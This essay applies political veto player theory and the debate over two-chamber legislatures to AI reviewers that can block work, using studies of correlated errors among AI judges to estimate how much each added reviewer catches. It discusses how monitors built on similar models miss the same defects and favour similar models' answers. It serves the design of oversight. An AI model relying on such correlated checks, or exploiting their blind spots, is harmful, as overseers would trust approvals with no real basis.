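# Why partially correlated AI reviewers are not fully absorbed veto players

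## Veto players, the absorption rule and AI reviewers

Veto player theory, from comparative politics, studies how hard it is to change a law or policy. Veto players are the actors who must all agree to a change, such as a president and the two chambers of a legislature, or the parties in a coalition government. Having more of them usually makes change harder. But an actor who wants exactly what another already wants adds no new obstacle, so the theory's absorption rule leaves such actors out of the count.

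If several AI models can each block a piece of work, each holds a veto, but the absorption rule does not by itself justify counting them as one veto player when they run on the same underlying model. The rule concerns political actors with fixed preferences. An AI reviewer can have the right aim and still miss a defect, and two reviewers with the same aim can miss different defects.

### Veto players and the winset

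The political scientist George Tsebelis set out veto player theory in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995). He wanted a single property, the capacity to change policy, by which to compare countries whether they were presidential or parliamentary, had one chamber or two, or had two parties or many. He defines a veto player as an individual or collective actor who must agree before the status quo, the policy now in force, can change. He calls veto players institutional if the constitution creates them, as it does presidents and chambers, and partisan if they are parties in a governing coalition.

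Tsebelis counts a chamber as a veto player only if it has the power to block a bill. He therefore excludes the upper chambers of Britain and Austria, whatever their prestige, because they can delay a bill but the lower chamber can eventually overrule them.

He then puts the players on a map. Suppose legislators are setting the defense budget and the social security budget. Every pair of budgets is a point on a plane, and each legislator has an ideal point, the pair he prefers to all others. The model assumes that he likes an outcome less the farther it lies from that point, in whatever direction. So he will accept any proposal that is closer to his ideal point than the status quo is. Draw a circle around his ideal point that passes through the status quo, and the proposals he accepts are the ones inside it. Where every player must agree, a proposal can pass only if it lies inside all the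 circles at once. That overlap is the winset of the status quo: the set of outcomes that every veto player prefers to what is there now. (A chamber or a party is a crowd of people voting by majority and has no ideal point in the strict sense. Tsebelis uses a central point in its place, with a margin for internal disagreement.)

Tsebelis measures how much change is possible by the size of the winset. If it is small, only small changes can pass. Adding a veto player cannot enlarge it, because whatever satisfies four players also satisfies any three of them. Moving two players farther apart along the same line cannot enlarge it either.

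The winset is empty when the status quo lies in the unanimity core, the set of outcomes that the players would not unanimously agree to change because any move would leave at least one of them worse off. For players on a line, the core is the segment between the two outermost ideal points. For three players on a plane, it is the triangle with their ideal points at its corners.

### Two versions of the absorption rule

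In 1995, Tsebelis used the absorption rule to count legislative chambers. If two chambers have the same political composition, he wrote, "the two veto players are identical and should be counted as only one." His examples were Italy, Belgium and Holland, where the upper chamber had become an exact duplicate of the lower one, so the two counted as one for the purpose of changing policy. In Germany, Switzerland and the United States, the upper chamber represents the states or cantons of a federation and often has a different majority, so it counts separately unless an election produces identical majorities in both chambers. He applied the same test to presidents.

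He also said that institutional players may be absorbed, but that parties, as a rule of thumb, count as distinct. His reason was empirical, since the geometry allows one party to absorb another. Parties rarely hold nearly identical positions, because under proportional representation two parties that agree on most things will emphasize their remaining differences to win votes.

The broader version of the absorption rule also covers new players that don't duplicate an existing one. In the introduction to *Veto Players*, Tsebelis (2002) defines the rule as the condition under which adding a veto player affects neither policy stability nor policy outcomes. A player meets this condition if it is located "among" the others. For example, an extra coalition party can be absorbed if its preferences lie among those of its partners, and Tsebelis warns that simply counting veto players may mislead for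 this reason.

*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000), a slightly earlier article, defines "among" exactly. A new player is absorbed if he belongs to the Pareto set of the existing players, also called their unanimity core. To prove this, suppose the existing players all prefer some proposal to the status quo, while a newcomer inside their core prefers the status quo. The perpendicular bisector of the line between the proposal and the status quo separates those who prefer the proposal from those who prefer the status quo. All the existing players are on the proposal's side, and so is the whole of the core, which lies between them. The newcomer would have to be on the other side, and therefore outside the core, which contradicts the assumption. So the newcomer would not block any proposal that the existing players would all accept.

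The two versions can give different counts for the same country. For most of the postwar period, the small Free Democratic Party governed Germany in coalition with one of the two large parties, and its position lay between theirs. When the large party in opposition controlled the upper chamber, the 1995 article counted three veto players. If the three lie on one line, the broader rule leaves two, because the large parties at the ends absorb the small one between them.

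### An example on a line

Suppose two veto players, A and B, must agree on a one-dimensional policy such as a tax rate. A's ideal point is 4 and B's is 5. A third player, C, whose ideal point is 4.5, then receives a veto. According to Steffen Ganghof's *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (2003), a player with ideal point x accepts anything between the status quo x₀ and 2x − x₀, the point equally far from x on the other side.

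| Status quo | A (4) accepts | B (5) accepts | C (4.5) accepts | Winset of A and B | Winset of A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 9 | 0 to 8 | 0 to 8 |
| 10 | −2 to 10 | 0 to 10 | −1 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 |
| 4.8 | 3.2 to 4.8 | 4.8 to 5.2 | 4.2 to 4.8 | empty | empty |

With a status quo of 0, A rejects everything above 8 and C rejects everything above 9, so C's veto has no effect. With a status quo of 10, B rejects everything below 0 and C rejects everything below −1, so C's veto again has no effect. This holds for any status quo, because C's limit always falls between A's and B's and so can never be the tightest. A sets the limit when the status quo is below 4, B sets it when the status quo is above 5, and between 4 and 5 the two of them already rule out any change. A player at 6, however, would shrink the winset by a fifth with a status quo of 10,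 because such a player accepts only outcomes between 2 and 10.

This result depends both on C's position and on the assumption that players accept any improvement, however small. Ganghof doubts that opposition parties behave like this, since helping a government succeed may lose them votes. He suggests measuring how far from its ideal point a party will accept a policy, relative to how far away the status quo is. Suppose C accepts only policies within 0.6 of that distance, while A and B still accept any gain. With the status quo at 0 and C's ideal point at 4.5, C now accepts outcomes from 1.8 to 7.2, and the winset shrinks at both ends. C is no longer absorbed, even though its ideal point is still between the other two. The rule therefore needs a fixed link between what a player wants and what it vetoes, which the circles provide in Tsebelis's model.

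### Players who are close but distinct

Absorption is all or nothing, but how much a second veto player constrains policy is a matter of degree. With A alone and a status quo of 10, the winset runs from −2 to 10, a length of 12. Giving B a veto at 5 shortens it to 10. If B's ideal point were 8 instead, the winset would run only from 6 to 10, a length of 4. A second player close to the first thus adds little constraint, and the constraint grows with the distance between them. Even a close player can still block a change, however. With a status quo of 4.5, A alone would move policy to 4, but B, only one unit away from A, blocks any move that A wants.

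Tsebelis's treatment of the United States shows how much can depend on whether players are considered close or identical. In 1995 Tsebelis wrote that after the 1992 election the president, the House and the Senate agreed on at least some dimensions and should count as one player, and he pointed to quick action on family leave. In the 2000 article he described the three in 1993–94 as close but not identical, and counted them separately because American majorities are too unstable for one party label to stand for a common position. He also drew the status quo inside the triangle formed by the president, House and Senate to explain why President Clinton's ambitious healthcare plan failed while small changes remained possible. The second treatment seems better, because counting the three as one player would have hidden the disagreements that mattered for the plan.

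### A pipeline with AI reviewers

Now replace the legislature with a pipeline for checking work. One AI system produces something, for example a change to a computer program. Several reviewers then examine it. A reviewer here is an AI model, or one run of a model, that can approve or block the work; two runs of the same model are two reviewers, since a model can give different answers to the same request. Under the any-veto rule, the work is blocked if at least one reviewer objects. Each reviewer is then a veto player in the literal sense. (If the producing system may ignore an objection, the reviewer is in the position of the British upper chamber and holds no veto.)

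A reviewer can miss a defect or raise a false alarm, which is an objection to work that has no defect. The miss rate is the share of defective items that a reviewer approves. If the existing reviewers' verdicts stay the same, giving another reviewer a veto can only reduce the number of defective items that get through and increase the number of sound items that the pipeline blocks.

Whether reviewers err on the same items also matters. Error correlation, written ρ, measures this over a stated set of items. For defect detection, the set contains only defective items, because including sound work would mix misses with false alarms. Suppose two reviewers each look at 100 defective programs and each approve 20 of them. If they approve the same 20, ρ is 1. If they have only 4 in common, the overlap expected by chance, ρ is 0. If they have 12 in common, ρ is 0.5. Most of their misses then coincide,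 but each still blocks 8 defective programs that the other approves. The added catch is the share of defective programs that a further reviewer blocks after all the earlier ones have approved them, and for given miss rates it falls as ρ rises.

Part of Tsebelis's reasoning applies unchanged to this pipeline. The work that gets through is the overlap of what each reviewer approves, just as the winset is the overlap of what each veto player accepts, so another veto never enlarges it. This holds whatever the preferences are, but absorption also depends on how preferences determine votes. In the spatial model, a player's ideal point determines his vote on every proposal, so two players with the same ideal point always vote alike and the second cannot remove anything from the overlap. A reviewer's aim does not determine its verdicts in this way. Two reviewers can both aim to block defective work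 and approve the rest, but one may notice a faulty line that the other misses.

Ganghof raises a similar problem in political science. He objects that Tsebelis takes policy positions as given, although actors derive them from more basic goals and from beliefs about what a policy will do. In German tax law, for example, politicians and constitutional judges both accept the principle of taxing different kinds of income equally. But the parties must weigh it against budgets, elections and economic efficiency, and they nearly always end up favoring unequal taxation. The court has to ask what is legally defensible and may insist on equality. Tsebelis expects that a court will usually be absorbed if the parties choose judges whose positions they know. Ganghof answers that parties may instead choose judges who share their goals, and that such judges can still veto the parties' laws.

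So even in politics, a shared goal is not enough for absorption; the players must also take the same position on the proposal in front of them. The German judges differ from the parties for a lasting reason, the constraints of their office, and one could in principle place them at a different point on the map. But two reviewers built on one model may have the same goal, instructions and constraints, and differ only in which defects they miss. The absorption rule is based on players' preferences, so it is unclear how it applies to reviewers that have the same goal but make errors on different items.

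## The case for counting reviewers built on one model as one

The English utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham came to believe that a legislature should have a single chamber. According to Law & Liberty's *Blind Tradition?*, he argued that if two chambers represent the same people, the second is at best "useless" and at worst a complication that slows or deters necessary laws. *The Validity of Bicameralism* (O'Brien, 2019) quotes his view that if the same voters had elected the US Senate and House of Representatives, "delay and expense" would have been the main evils of having a Senate, and perhaps the only ones. Bentham wrote in 1830 that if the second chamber is the wiser of the two, it ought to be the only chamber.

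John Stuart Mill gave the reason in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). Two chambers of similar composition "will obey the same influences", so whatever has a majority in one will probably have a majority in the other. Mill wrote "likely", not "certain", and he granted that the need for both to consent could sometimes obstruct a measure. (James Wilson, one of the American founders, argued that two such chambers can pool information better than one.)

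The objection looks stronger when the chambers are AI reviewers. Two chambers with the same voters still contain different people, whereas two runs of one model share the same training data and the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine the model's responses. If both runs also get the same prompt, little besides the randomness in how the model picks its words can make their verdicts differ. Suppose the model learned an outdated version of a programming library. Every run will then tend to approve code that misuses the new version, and a tenth run will help no more than a second. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites similar evidence from Wu and colleagues, who found that the code one model writes varies less than the code it learned from, and that changing the prompt or the amount of randomness does not fix this.

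On this view, extra reviewers can do harm because people treat agreement as evidence. A team will trust a program more if three reviewers approved it than if only one did. If the three approvals are one opinion repeated, the added trust has no basis, and the team may drop a human check it would otherwise have kept.

### Nine judges, about two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent opinion a panel of nine AI judges contains. The judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024 or 2025. Different models, mostly from different companies, should err together less than several runs of one model would. If even these judges amount to little more than a single vote, the case for counting runs of one model as one vote looks very strong.

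The main task was natural language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets, MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI. In AlphaNLI, the judge instead chooses between two possible explanations. A hundred people had labeled each item, and Kohli treated the majority's label as correct. On MNLI, the main dataset, individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items.

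Kohli then computed the error correlation for each of the 36 pairs of judges, counting errors of every kind, not just missed defects. On MNLI, the correlations averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.161 to 0.603. All nine judges were right on 290 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been expected to be wrong on fewer than one item.

The usual argument for panels is Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If each voter is right more often than not, and they vote independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable, approaching certainty as the panel grows. Kohli simulated nine independent judges with the same error patterns as the real ones, allowing for some items being harder than others. The table compares the simulation's prediction with the real panel's majority-vote results. The last row is RewardBench, a test in which the judge picks the better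 of two answers.

| Dataset | Mean error correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, adding eight judges to the best one improved the result by 0.2 percentage points, which is within the noise. On the other three datasets, the best judge did better alone. This is close to Bentham's remark about the wiser chamber. However, a user would have to know which judge is best, and Kohli could tell only because the correct labels were available.

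The result is hard to change. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness left the MNLI figure between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Kohli also tried established ways of weighting the votes, but the stable ones closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the prediction. Using judges from different companies also helped little. Pairs from the same family had an average correlation only 0.047 higher than other pairs, and the three most correlated pairs were all from different families.

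Kohli's data also support the concern about false confidence. The nine judges gave the same label on 319 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them, so about one unanimous verdict in eleven was wrong. Kohli puts the figure for independent judges at about one in 5,000.

### Where the number 2.18 comes from

The effective number of votes answers a specific question: how many independent judges would give an average as steady as this panel's? Give each of k judges an error score on every item, 1 if the judge is wrong and 0 if it is right. Assume that every score has the same variance σ² and that every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ. The average of the k scores then has the variance

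(kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²) / k² = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

because the sum contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances. For n independent judges the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Kohli takes the formula from the statistician Leslie Kish. Survey researchers use it when they interview people in clusters, such as neighbors, whose answers resemble one another. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, n is 9 / 4.128, or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same average correlation brings n closer to 1/ρ, which here is 2.56, but never past it.

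| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.391 | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.44 | 1.11 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.19 | 1 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.46 | 2.18 | 1.22 | 1 |
| No limit | No limit | 5 | 2.56 | 1.25 | 1 |

The real judges don't all have the same pairwise correlation, but the formula fits them well. Kohli computed the effective number of votes for every subset of the nine judges, and panels of five averaged 1.96. Going from five judges to all nine therefore added only 0.22 votes on average.

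### Larger panels and related models

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the measurement with 32 judges on the same three language-inference datasets and found 1.97, 2.23 and 2.00 effective votes. A different panel of 32, which judged whether online comments in a fourth dataset were toxic, had 1.68. They used more than three times as many judges as Kohli but found no more effective votes. Solving the formula for the average correlation gives about 0.43 to 0.49 on the first three datasets, somewhat higher than Kohli's.

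Kim and colleagues looked at far more models, over 350 in all, and measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random picking. On another, with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, and so did more accurate models. Two of Meta's Llama models, one apparently a version of the other with image input added, come close to the case of reviewers built on one model. They were among the pairs that agreed most, picking the same answer on 97% of the questions both missed.

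These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. A reviewer that can only approve or block can be wrong about a defective program only by approving it, so two reviewers that both miss a defect always agree. How much a second veto adds depends on how often one reviewer is right when the other is wrong.

In a second result that applies more directly to review, Kim and colleagues used one model's answers, with no answer key, to grade other models. The grader accepted a wrong answer whenever it would have given the same one, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. The same could happen when one model both writes and reviews a program, because the misunderstanding that produced a defect would also lead the model to miss it in review.

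Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, studied this bias with a measure of similarity that corrects for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement can make accurate models look similar. Their measure counts only agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They had nine AI judges mark free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that were more similar to it, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to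 41%.

Goel and colleagues then compared 130 models and found that mistakes became more alike as models became more accurate. They compared each model only with others of similar accuracy from different developers, so the trend doesn't come from companies reusing their own models. If the trend continues, better reviewers will miss fewer defects but will more often miss the same ones, so newer models may not make panels more independent. The evidence comes from multiple-choice tests, however, and Goel and colleagues point out that for some tasks checking a solution is easier than producing one.

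### Why two effective votes are not one

This evidence argues strongly against treating nine approvals as nine independent opinions, but it does not show that the reviewers count as one. Under the absorption rule, an absorbed player changes nothing, and the effective number falls to exactly 1 only when ρ is exactly 1. Kohli's 95% interval for the effective number of the nine judges on MNLI is 2.07 to 2.31.

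A redundant judge can make a panel less accurate, and that is evidence against absorption. When Kohli removed Gemini 2.5 Pro from the panel, accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points. This supports Bentham, since the panel did better with fewer members. But it also means that removing this judge changed at least 13 of the 1,000 verdicts, whereas removing a fully absorbed player would have changed none.

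For two reviewers one can work out how much the second contributes. Let each have a miss rate m, and let ρ be their error correlation over defective items. The share of defective items that both miss is m² + ρm(1 − m). Subtracting this from m gives the second reviewer's added catch:

added catch = m(1 − m)(1 − ρ)

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20 of 100 defective programs, and use Kohli's 0.391 for the correlation. The second reviewer then blocks about 10 of the 20 programs that the first let through. Adding the second reviewer cuts the number of defective programs that get past by about half, even though the effective number of reviewers is only 1.44.

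Both figures are correct because they measure different things. The effective number describes the average of the judges' errors, which is a reasonable guide to a panel that decides by majority vote. A judge who alone sees the problem loses that vote eight to one but blocks the work under the any-veto rule.

Kohli's counts show how often majority voting can discard a correct label. The panel's verdict was wrong on 280 of the 1,000 MNLI items, but all nine judges were wrong on only 51 of those. On the other 229, at least one judge had the right label but was outvoted.

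The judges disagreed on 681 items, and the majority's label was right on 63.1% of those, or about 430. A rule that let any dissent block the verdict would therefore stop 251 of the 280 wrong labels. (The 251 are the 229 plus 22 items on which all nine judges were wrong but did not all choose the same wrong label.) The rule would also hold back about 430 of the 720 correct labels, which is too many for most pipelines. With a single judge there is no disagreement to detect, so the rule would stop none of that judge's errors. The eight extra judges add almost nothing to the accuracy of the vote, but their disagreements help a great deal in flagging possible errors, though with many false alarms.

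The noise comes partly from the test. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and 36 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong came from the third with the most human disagreement. It is easier to judge whether a program crashes than to interpret an ambiguous sentence. Kohli also cautions that correlations may differ in code review, which the experiments did not cover.

With three or more reviewers, the effective number does not even determine how many defects will get past an any-veto rule. Two panels of three reviewers might each review 100 defective programs. In both panels, every reviewer misses 20 programs and every pair has 10 misses in common, so ρ is 0.375 and the effective number is 1.71.

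- In the first panel, 30 programs each get past exactly two reviewers, and the third reviewer objects every time. The any-veto rule lets no defective program through. A majority vote lets through all 30, which is worse than using one reviewer.
- In the second panel, 10 programs get past all three reviewers and another 30 get past only one. Either rule lets 10 defective programs through.

The two panels have the same pairwise correlations, but the any-veto rule stops every defect in one and lets a tenth through in the other. The result depends on whether all three reviewers miss the same programs, and an average over pairs doesn't show that.

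Li and colleagues also found that their real panels had no single effective number of votes, because three ways of calculating it from the same answers gave different results. Counting only right and wrong gave about two votes, as above. Across the three datasets, the 32 judges matched the full spread of human labels as closely as 2.3 to 3.75 randomly chosen people would, and showed as much variety in their departures from that spread as 4.2 to 6.5 people would. Li and colleagues could also always improve a small panel of the most accurate judges by replacing one or two of them with models that ranked 15th or lower out of 32. This raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, because the judges they removed had largely duplicated the others.

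These studies mostly compare different models, and two runs of one model probably have a higher correlation than the 0.391 that Kohli measured. Counting two such runs as one reviewer is therefore more accurate than counting Kohli's panel as one. But the evidence shows at most that the second run is nearly absorbed. Suppose the two runs' verdicts on defective programs had a correlation of 0.95 and each run missed a fifth of those programs. Adding the second run would block 8 more of every 1,000 defective programs. That may not be worth the delay and expense for a hobby project, but it may be for a bank if one of those eight programs would have exposed customer records.

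## The case that a reviewer with the same aims still catches more errors

In the 1790s Pennsylvania replaced its one-chamber legislature with a two-chamber one, and the same citizens elected both chambers at the same time and place. Critics said this removed every benefit of having two. Earlier defenders of second chambers had relied on filling them with a different group, such as the British aristocracy. Law & Liberty points out that James Wilson therefore had to find a new argument.

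Wilson, in *Collected Works of James Wilson, vol. 2*, conceded that the objection would be irresistible if having the same voters elect both houses removed all the benefits of a second house. But he thought two benefits would remain. Each house wants a good reputation with the voters, so rivalry will make it draft more carefully if it knows that the other is looking for flaws. He also expected the second house to find something to correct, however careful the first had been, and he called the result a "double source of information, precision, and sagacity".

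The argument from scrutiny carries over to AI reviewers because it requires only that the first check misses some errors and the second finds some of them. The argument from rivalry doesn't carry over easily, because AI reviewers have no voters to impress.

Bentham asked whose wishes the second chamber adds, and Wilson asked what mistakes it might notice. The legal scholar Vermeule (2011), in *Second Opinions and Institutional Design*, calls the first preference aggregation and the second judgment aggregation. He argues that the idea of a second opinion belongs to judgment aggregation. It assumes that the question has better and worse answers, and that the people answering it share a goal but each have only part of the information. Some second opinions are only advice. When they are binding, usually nothing happens unless both opinion givers approve, which is the any-veto rule.

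### Rogers's model of two identical chambers

*An Informational Rationale for Congruent Bicameralism* (Rogers, 2001) formalizes the argument. The two chambers in Rogers's model have identical preferences, so the absorption rule would count them as one. Unlike the spatial model, his model includes uncertainty about the facts on which a good law depends. He found that a second chamber can still improve the objective quality of legislation.

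As Testa summarizes in *Bicameralism*, each chamber first makes its own assessment of the state of the world. The chambers then share what they have learned while reconciling their versions of the bill, and the law they pass reflects both assessments. Testa also writes that in a purely spatial model a second chamber representing the same voters is "at best irrelevant". The two models lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of chambers, and they differ only in whether legislators can be mistaken.

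The result depends on the chambers deliberating out of each other's hearing, or being "acoustically separated," in Rogers's phrase. Law & Liberty compares this to a company that assigns two teams to the same problem, expecting them to start from different insights and develop different ideas. If the teams sat in one room, they might all follow the first suggestion.

Requiring a second assessment can prevent wrong approvals but cause more wrong rejections, as a made-up case shows. Suppose a legislature is considering a flood barrier that is worth building only if the river floods often, and the odds of that are even. Both chambers want the barrier if it is useful and not otherwise. Each holds its own inquiry. Whether or not the river floods often, each inquiry is right 80% of the time, and the two err independently. A single chamber that followed its inquiry would approve 20% of useless barriers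 and reject 20% of useful ones. If both chambers had to approve, and each followed its own inquiry, the legislature would approve 4% of useless barriers and reject 36% of useful ones.

Both figures have moved by 16 percentage points, so requiring two approvals is an improvement only if building a useless barrier is a worse mistake than failing to build a useful one. This is why the exchange of information in Rogers's model matters. When the inquiries disagree, the chambers can compare their evidence and may work out which inquiry is wrong, whereas a veto without that exchange stops the project.

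Law & Liberty's *Testing the Logic of Veto Points* notes that American second chambers are not pure veto players, because they can also propose bills. An AI reviewer that may only approve or block can't offer a better version or explain its doubts. Rogers's result therefore supports the claim that a second check can be useful even when the aims are identical, but it doesn't show how useful a reviewer with only a veto will be.

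### A second check needs time and resources

Law & Liberty also mentions that each chamber may leave the hard work to the other, a problem Wilson overlooked. Brown and Garlick (2024), in *Bicameralism Hinges on Legislative Professionalism*, argue that Rogers's model rests on a related, unstated assumption that each chamber has the resources to examine the other's bills properly. American states are a good place to test that assumption, since their legislatures range from nearly full-time bodies to ones that meet for a few weeks a year.

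Utah is at the part-time end. Its legislature passed an average of 462 bills a year in sessions with 33 working days, and its members have no personal staff. The median bill that passed spent 6.7 minutes on the floor of the chamber where it began and 4.7 minutes on the floor of the other. Brown and Garlick subtract an estimated two and a half minutes for voting in each chamber, which leaves 4.2 and 2.2 minutes for everything else. The Utah senate's rules require two separate votes on each bill, but the senate skipped one for 33% of its own successful bills and 58% of those from the house.

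Brown and Garlick then looked at 186,453 bills from 44 states between 2009 and 2018. For each state and two-year period, they calculated the share of bills sent from one chamber to the other that also passed there. The average was 73.4%. In states with long sessions (one standard deviation above the mean, on a logarithmic scale), the rate was about 11 percentage points lower than in states with short ones (one standard deviation below). When different parties controlled the two chambers, the rate was only 5 or 6 points lower, and the statistical evidence for that difference was weak. This surprised Brown and Garlick because political scientists have generally expected disagreement between the chambers to matter most.

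This is good evidence that a second chamber's behavior depends on its capacity, but weaker evidence that the extra rejections were deserved, because Brown and Garlick counted all failed bills, whatever the reason. In one of their own examples, horse racing briefly became illegal in Massachusetts in 2018 because the senate president held up a bill in retaliation for the house's inaction on something the senate wanted. Massachusetts has one of the most professional legislatures, with two capable chambers, but this veto had nothing to do with finding errors. The comparison is also almost entirely between states, since session lengths changed little within any state over the decade.

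For AI reviewers, capacity includes access to the whole program, permission to run it, and enough computing time to reason about it. A second reviewer that sees only a one-paragraph summary has a veto but, much like a Utah senator on the last day of the session, lacks the capacity to review what it is approving.

### How much a second reviewer adds

The formula for the added catch, m(1 − m)(1 − ρ), follows from the definition of correlation. Each reviewer scores 1 for a defect it misses and 0 for one it catches. If both reviewers have miss rate m, each one's scores have mean m and variance m(1 − m).

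If two reviewers each miss a share m of defects and their errors are independent, both miss m² of the defects. If their errors have correlation ρ, that share increases by the covariance, ρm(1 − m), to m² + ρm(1 − m). The second reviewer catches the rest of the defects that the first one misses, which is (1 − ρ)m(1 − m) of all defects.

Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of defective programs and the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.4. Then 17.4% of defective programs (0.09 + 0.4 × 0.21) get past both reviewers, so adding the second reviewer raises detection from 70% to 82.6%. If their errors were independent, detection would rise to 91%.

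The last factor in the formula is the share of the second reviewer's benefit that remains when the reviewers' errors are correlated. A second reviewer with independent errors would have added 21 percentage points, and the actual gain is 12.6, or 60% of that. A correlation of 0.4 thus removes 40% of the benefit, whatever the miss rate, as long as both reviewers have the same one.

The second reviewer catches 70% of all defective programs but only 42% of those the first reviewer lets through (12.6 out of every 30). The programs that get past the first reviewer are harder than average for the second one too. The 70% rate therefore overstates how many of the remaining defects the second reviewer will stop, but it still catches many that the first one misses.

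### The price in false alarms

The same algebra applies to false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly objects to a share f of sound programs, then under the any-veto rule a second reviewer raises the share blocked from f to f + f(1 − f)(1 − ρ), where ρ is now the correlation between the reviewers' false alarms. With f at 5% and ρ at 0.4, the share blocked rises from 5% to 7.85%.

| Error correlation | Defective programs blocked by two reviewers (m = 30%) | Sound programs blocked by two reviewers (f = 5%) |
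|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.0% | 9.75% |
| 0.4 | 82.6% | 7.85% |
| 0.8 | 74.2% | 5.95% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 5.00% |

An increase of 12.6 points in detection for 2.85 points in false alarms looks like a bargain, but most pipelines see far more sound work than defective work. Suppose 100 programs in 1,000 are defective. The first reviewer blocks 70 of these and 45 of the 900 sound ones, so about six in ten of its objections are correct. The second reviewer then blocks about 13 more defective programs and about 26 more sound ones. Only one in three of these additional objections is correct. The second reviewer is exactly as good as the first, but the first has already caught most of the defects that are easy to find. Whether to keep the second comes down to whether letting a defect through costs more than about two false alarms. For a payment system it surely does. (Experiments on repeated AI review have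 measured how large the gains are in practice.)

The correlation for misses can differ from the correlation for false alarms. Reviewers built on the same model might miss nearly the same defects but raise false alarms almost independently. With a correlation of 0.9 for misses and 0 for false alarms, the second reviewer in this example would block about 2 more defective programs and about 43 more sound ones. It would be nearly absorbed as a detector of defects but would still veto many sound programs.

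### When a second reviewer adds nothing

With equal miss rates, any correlation below 1 guarantees some added catch. With unequal miss rates it doesn't. The share missed by both reviewers is then

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

Suppose the first reviewer misses 20 of 100 defective programs and the second misses 40, including all 20 that the first missed. The second reviewer then catches nothing that the first missed, yet the correlation ρ between their misses is only (0.2 − 0.08) / 0.196, or about 0.61. This is the highest correlation possible with these miss rates, because the number of programs both reviewers miss can't exceed the number the better one misses.

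Two reviewers that each miss 20% and have a correlation of 0.61 would together catch about 6 more programs in 100 than either alone, but in the unequal case the same correlation comes with no gain. A moderate correlation is therefore not enough to show that both reviewers are worth having.

The order of the reviewers changes how much the second one adds, but total detection is 80% either way. If the weaker reviewer goes first, the stronger one adds 20 percentage points. A reviewer with a lower miss rate than the one before it always adds at least the difference between the two rates. A second reviewer can add nothing only if it is no better than the first, as may happen with a smaller and cheaper version of the same model.

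The weaker, nested reviewer resembles a veto player inside the unanimity core, who can differ from each of the other players but never rejects a proposal they would all accept. Similarly, the weaker reviewer differs from the stronger one on many programs but never catches a defect the stronger one misses.

The resemblance extends to groups. Suppose that of 100 defective programs, reviewer A blocks numbers 1 to 40, B blocks 41 to 80, and C blocks 21 to 60. C's errors have a correlation of only about 0.17 with A's and with B's. If A were the only other reviewer, C would catch 20 programs that A misses. But when A and B are both present, C adds nothing, because A or B already blocks every program that C blocks.

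Nesting among reviewers differs from absorption in the spatial case in two ways. First, a player inside the core is absorbed for every possible proposal, because absorption follows from the geometry. Nesting is observed only on a particular set of defects, and a new kind of defect could end it. Second, full absorption also depends on how the reviewers treat sound work. If the weaker reviewer raises even one false alarm that the stronger one doesn't, it changes which work passes and so isn't fully absorbed. In that case it makes the review worse, because it blocks good work and catches nothing new.

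A second reviewer is useful if and only if it sometimes catches a defect that the first missed. This condition is simpler than any statement about correlation, and one can check it directly by giving the second reviewer defective programs that the first approved and counting how many it blocks.

### Where differing errors come from

Two reviewers with the same aim can differ in their random choices, information, instructions, or underlying model. Some of these differences help more than others, and Vermeule's account of second opinions helps explain why. He distinguishes random error, which tends to cancel out when one averages several estimates, from systematic bias, which cancels out only if the estimators have different and uncorrelated biases. A similar distinction holds for the any-veto rule, even though it involves no averaging. A repeated run can catch a defect that the first run missed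 by chance, but the conditions or the model must change to catch one that the model would always miss under the same conditions.

Because sampling is random, two runs with identical instructions may reason differently, and only one may find a given defect. Let p be the probability that a run misses a particular defect. If the runs are independent, both miss it with probability p², and the first misses it while the second catches it with probability p(1 − p). The average of p(1 − p) over a set of defects is the expected fraction that only the second run catches.

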